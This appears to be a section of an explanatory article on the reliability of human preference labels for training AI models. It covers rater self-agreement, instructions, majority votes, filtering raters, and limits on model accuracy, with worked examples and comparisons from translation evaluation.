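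Instructions do not always remove stable differences between raters either. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, written instructions raised agreement from 0.56 to 0.80 among readers measuring part of the urethra on prostate scans. But in *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, a training lecture raised kappa only from 0.20 to 0.25 among 211 participants. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, doctors rated the severity of a facial movement disorder before and after a session meant to align their ratings. Their differences shrank somewhat, but they kept much the same pattern of strictness and leniency.

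Agreement can also rise without clearer instructions. When the two Estonian annotators rescored their 250 texts after four months, their new scores correlated better with each other (0.678) than with each annotator's own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). This could suggest that they had come to share a clearer idea of subjectivity, but *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* describes no change to the definition or the scale between rounds. The new instructions explained that the aim was to see how scores might differ after that interval.

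The set of texts did change. The researchers chose 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score had differed from the average of the other two by more than 50 points. Selecting for disagreement makes first scores look less reliable than they are. Across all 1,000 texts, these two annotators' first scores correlated at 0.627, so much of the apparent improvement may be a return to that level.

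Selection may not explain all of it. A fourth annotator later scored the full dataset, and on these 250 texts those scores correlated at only 0.420 and 0.403 with the original two annotators' new scores. The original two therefore seem to have shared something the fourth annotator lacked. Both had already scored 1,000 texts, and both received the disputed texts in a single batch, while the fourth annotator saw them mixed with ordinary ones.

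*RubricBench* (2026) provides better evidence that criteria can affect the floor. It tests rubrics, the lists of criteria that people and AI models write for judging responses. Two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of responses with each kind of rubric. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% with AI-written ones.

If raters match a fixed answer 92% of the time and their judgments are independent, their average reversal rate is at most $2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08$, or about 15%. That is well below the 26% in the text-labelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. With the AI-written rubrics, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 48%, because a bad rubric might lead raters to the same wrong answer each time or leave them guessing. The study therefore shows that raters given good criteria can have a low reversal rate,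 but a team would need repeat judgments under both rubrics to know whether the criteria lowered it.

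## What to do once the floor is known

Suppose a team plans to have 40 raters label 20,000 pairs of responses by choosing the more helpful one in each pair. In a trial round, two raters label each of 1,000 pairs, and two weeks later the raters repeat 500 of their judgments. They agree with each other 70% of the time and with themselves 82% of the time. Instability therefore accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement between raters, and stable differences account for the other 12. Instructions that removed every stable difference but left instability unchanged would raise agreement to 82%.

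Both rates contain sampling error. If the judgments are independent, the margin is about ±2.8 points on agreement between raters and ±3.4 points on self-agreement. Together they give a margin of ±4.4 points on the stable part, so that part could be between 8 and 16 points.

Published agreement figures can be just as imprecise. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, three annotators gave each question one of two labels. Their pairwise agreement for Norwegian was 77%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 83%. That 12-point interval is as wide as the stable part in the invented project.

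### Different readings or different tastes

*Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends better instructions both when the existing ones are vague and when a label depends on the annotator's values. For preference labels, these two cases need different responses, because rewriting the instructions can settle a difference in taste only by overriding some raters.

To tell whether raters read the definition of "helpful" differently or have different tastes, the team could ask them to define the word before showing them any pairs. Asking them to explain particular labels is less reliable, because participants in Wu's study readily justified choices they had not made. The team could then take 40 pairs on which two raters made opposite choices and both repeated them, and ask each rater which response better fits the written definition and which they would rather receive. If the raters disagree about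 which response fits, they probably read the definition differently. If they agree about that but would rather receive different responses, their labels probably followed their tastes.

Suppose the raters disagree about the definition on 25 of the 40 pairs. Then about 7.5 of the 12 stable points come from different readings of the definition and 4.5 from different tastes. The split is rough because 40 pairs is a small sample and these pairs overrepresent firm, opposite views. But a trial of new instructions could not provide even a rough split, because agreement can rise whether the new text corrects a misunderstanding or tells raters to set their tastes aside.

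Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether matching the remedy to the cause helps. Their annotation tool measured each person's own uncertainty separately from disagreement within the group as people rated word similarity and the toxicity of comments. For the most uncertain tenth of items, extra context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% for word similarity and 26% for toxicity. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines written after group discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%, respectively. Items selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again, which may explain part of these reductions. Adding context to every item increased disagreement between people by 2% to 4%, perhaps because people who had been unsure formed firmer, opposing views.

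### What more raters per pair can achieve

The 82% limit applies to single labels, and a majority vote can be more repeatable than the people who cast it. Suppose every rater picks the same usual choice on 80% of occasions. Two single labels agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. A three-person majority picks the usual choice with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

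so two independent three-person majorities agree with probability $0.896^2 + 0.104^2$, or about 81%. Two five-person majorities agree about 89% of the time.

Majority voting doesn't raise agreement on pairs where either label is equally likely. Suppose 64% of pairs are like this and everyone always agrees on the rest. Two single labels then agree 68% of the time, and so do two majority votes, however many labels each one uses. The team can't tell this case from the first with three labels per pair, because 52% of pairs will be unanimous in both. With four labels, 15% of pairs split two against two in the first case and 24% in the second. The team could therefore collect four labels on a few hundred pairs before paying for three on all of them.

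Averages are different from votes because they preserve the size of a split. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, repeated a study in which people rated how similar two words were. Reliability was 0.574 for one rating and 0.940 for the average of 13. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that people will use. They show that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the second from the first:

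$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of one rating and $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings. In both 68% examples, $r_1$ is 0.36, so the average of three labels has a reliability of 0.63. The reliability of a majority vote also rises to 0.63 when every rater has the same usual choice, but it stays at 0.36 when the disagreement comes from coin tosses.

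A majority vote can also hide stable differences between raters. If 60% of raters always want sympathy and 40% always want a plan, two panels of 101 people will reach the same verdict 96% of the time, even though 40% of raters reject it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups it studied considered some content unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe.

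Small panels often include nobody from a minority group. If 10% of raters belong to a group, 73% of three-person panels and 21% of 15-person panels will have no member of it. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) needed more labels per item to recover a group's opinions as the group got smaller.

### Comparing the remedies

The costs of extra labels below use the estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair. Expert raters would cost more.

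| Option | What it offers this project | Cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the instructions | About 77% agreement if it fixes misreadings, 82% if it also overrides tastes | Writing, retraining and perhaps relabelling | Tastes that the new rule excludes |
| Use three raters per pair | More repeatable labels, unless most disagreement comes from ties | 40,000 extra labels, or $4,000 to $28,000 | Minority preferences |
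| Allow ties or record strength | A way to identify close pairs | Slightly slower judgments | Hard comparisons that raters call ties |
| Drop near-ties | Higher agreement on the remaining pairs | Labels the team has already bought | How the model handles close choices |
| Train on label proportions | A record of how divided raters were | Several labels on many pairs | Whether a split reflects taste or instability |
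| Stop | Money and time for other work | None at first | Remaining misreadings and later drift |

Revising the guidelines again makes sense if raters interpret a criterion differently and the team cares which interpretation they use. There is only weak evidence that revised guidelines also make individual raters more consistent, so the team should not count on a revision to reduce the 18 points of instability.

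Adding raters makes sense when most pairs have a usual choice and a wrong label would cause serious problems, as in a test set. For training, the same money would buy single labels on 40,000 new pairs, which might improve the model more. But quantity alone is not enough, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data.

Recording the strength of each preference takes little extra work and lets the team decide later how to treat close pairs. It helps only if the team uses that information, which is lost when the ratings are reduced to two-way labels. A tie option is best when "no meaningful difference" is a useful answer, although it can lead raters to change their labels more often when they judge the same pair again.

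Dropping near-ties can greatly increase measured self-agreement without making any rater more consistent. If 30% of the team's pairs are near-ties with a 45% reversal rate, the overall rate of 18% implies a rate of about 6% on the rest, so dropping the near-ties would raise self-agreement from 82% to 94%. One reason to drop them is that their labels contain little information about which response is better. But this can remove much of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of its 821 usable judgments after removing ties and slight preferences, so its reported accuracy doesn't show how well the model handles closer choices.

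Training on the proportion of labels that favour each response keeps close pairs in the data without treating them as certain. If 80% of labels favour response A, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of 1.39 between the two responses. A majority label treats the pair as a certain win for A, so training can keep increasing the difference. Training on proportions doesn't require special software, because training on each rater's label separately gives the same average loss. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practice, favours this approach for subjective tasks because it preserves minority views. But three labels per pair give only a coarse estimate of the proportion.

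### The danger of filtering raters

Removing the raters who reverse themselves most often can change whose preferences the labels represent. Suppose 24 of the 40 raters choose the more practical response on 95% of occasions and the other 16 choose it on 30%. The first group has a reversal rate of 9.5% and the second a rate of 42%. Removing the second group would raise self-agreement, but it would also exclude the people who usually wanted sympathy and increase the practical response's share of labels from 69% to 95%.

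Filtering changed verdicts in PluriHarms too, although the published figure of 18.6% of majority harm labels from Ghafouri and colleagues is probably too high.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common annotator filters on two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified spammers (careless or dishonest annotators). One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. The filters scored people mainly by how well their labels fitted everyone else's, and often removed honest annotators who disagreed. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators.

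Most spammers labelled much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so they would score as highly consistent on a repeat test. A rater who always clicks the left response would agree with themselves perfectly when pairs are repeated in the same order, and reverse every time the order is swapped. Comparisons that include an obviously bad response, and repeats with the order swapped, are therefore better tests of effort than a minimum self-agreement score. Before removing anyone, the team should check which preferences the removal would make less common in the data.

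### The decision

The team should revise its instructions once, because differences in how raters read them may explain about 7.5 points of disagreement. It can randomly give half of the raters a clearer definition of "helpful" and have two raters in each half label each of 1,000 pairs. The margin of error on the difference in agreement would be about ±4 points, small enough to detect the expected gain. These 4,000 labels would cost $400 to $2,800 at the prices above. Raters in each half should also label some pairs twice, so the team can see whether the new definition changes how often they reverse themselves.

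If agreement rises to about 77% and self-agreement stays near 82%, most of the remaining stable difference between raters is probably taste. The team should then stop revising, unless it wants one taste to prevail. It could collect one label for each of the 20,000 training pairs and record the strength of each preference. For a smaller test set, it could have several raters label each pair and keep every label.

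If the raters had instead agreed about the definition on nearly all 40 pairs, the team should have stopped before this revision.

### How accurate a model can be

Suppose the team had trained a model on the original labels, and it predicted 74% of new single labels. Two raters agreed on only 70%, so the model would have matched raters more often than they matched each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesized that agreement between raters approximates an upper limit on a classifier's performance. On that view, a score of 74% would look suspicious.

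But a model that always chooses the more popular response can match single labels more often than raters match each other. How much more often depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. In the two examples above with 68% agreement, the best possible model matches 80% of single labels when everyone has the same usual choice, but only 68% when the disagreement comes from coin tosses.

For two-way labels with agreement $A$, the best possible accuracy against single labels satisfies

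$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If a share $m$ of the labels on a pair favours the more popular response, two labels on that pair agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. This probability never exceeds $m$, which gives the lower bound. For a given average agreement, accuracy is highest when every pair has the same $m$, which gives the upper bound.

The right value of $A$ depends on what information the model has about the raters. For a model that has learned each rater's preferences, $A$ should be the self-agreement rate of 82%, which puts the limit between 82% and 90%. For a model that isn't given the rater's identity, $A$ should be the rate of agreement between raters, 70%, which puts the limit between 70% and 82%. The team's 74% could therefore be close to the limit or as much as 8 points below it.

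Richie, Grover and Tsui confirmed the main point with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). Two annotators labelled items using the same probabilistic rule, and a model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The kappa between annotators averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. With balanced labels, these correspond to 58% and 67.5% agreement. The formula puts the limit between 58% and 70%, so the model did well but did not exceed the limit. Because the annotators followed identical rules, the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice, as Richie and colleagues note. In many simulations where the annotators' rules differed, models also agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, but they could fall short when the models lacked information the annotators used.

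Some texts draw more real disagreement than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human labels. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched another human 89% of the time on texts where two people had agreed, and 66% of the time where the two had disagreed. If all texts were equally uncertain, these figures would be about the same. The limit is therefore below the upper end of its range, but by an unknown amount.

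Estimating the limit directly takes many labels per item. If three people choose between two labels by tossing coins, the majority label gets 75% of the votes on average, although its true share is 50%. With so few labels, using observed majorities therefore makes the best possible accuracy look too high. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. For a choice among seven emotion categories, different estimation methods put the best possible accuracy between 61% and 74%. That range is too wide to support a claim that a model has nearly reached the limit.

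### Automatic scores and human agreement in translation

Translation evaluation is one field where automatic scores have overtaken agreement between people. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used one set of expert error marks (MQM) as the reference for each test. They then measured how often automatic metrics, and people who had not supplied the reference, put two translations of the same passage in the same order as the reference, counting ties.

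| Test set | Best human score | Leading automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, English–German | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| 2020, Chinese–English | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| 2022, English–German | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| 2022, English–Chinese | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023, English–German | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| 2023, Chinese–English | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| 2024, English–Spanish | 63.8% | 69.2% |

Metrics led on the last four test sets. People did better when ranking whole translation systems, and often shared the top group with metrics.

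Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics have reached human parity. The passage-level measure tends to favour metrics because their scores are more finely graded than people's. The 2023 English–German comparison covered only 145 passages. In 2024, a metric that checked only fluency did at least as well as the human evaluators, which suggests that the test was too easy. A metric can also learn the habits of the people who supplied the reference, and one research group had deliberately trained a metric to match them.

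Instability is another reason for caution when comparing a metric with human evaluators. A metric that gives an item the same score every time can match the reference more often than a second person whose typical judgments are equally good, because the person's inconsistency lowers their agreement.

Proietti and colleagues suggest collecting several annotations per translation to form a consensus. This would make the reference more reliable, but it would not remove the metric's advantage in consistency. In the example where raters make their usual choice 80% of the time, replacing a single reference label with a three-person majority raises one person's score from 68% to 74% and a perfectly consistent model's from 80% to 90%, so the gap widens from 12 points to 16. When the reference is a panel's majority, a fairer human comparison is a second panel of three, which would score 81%.
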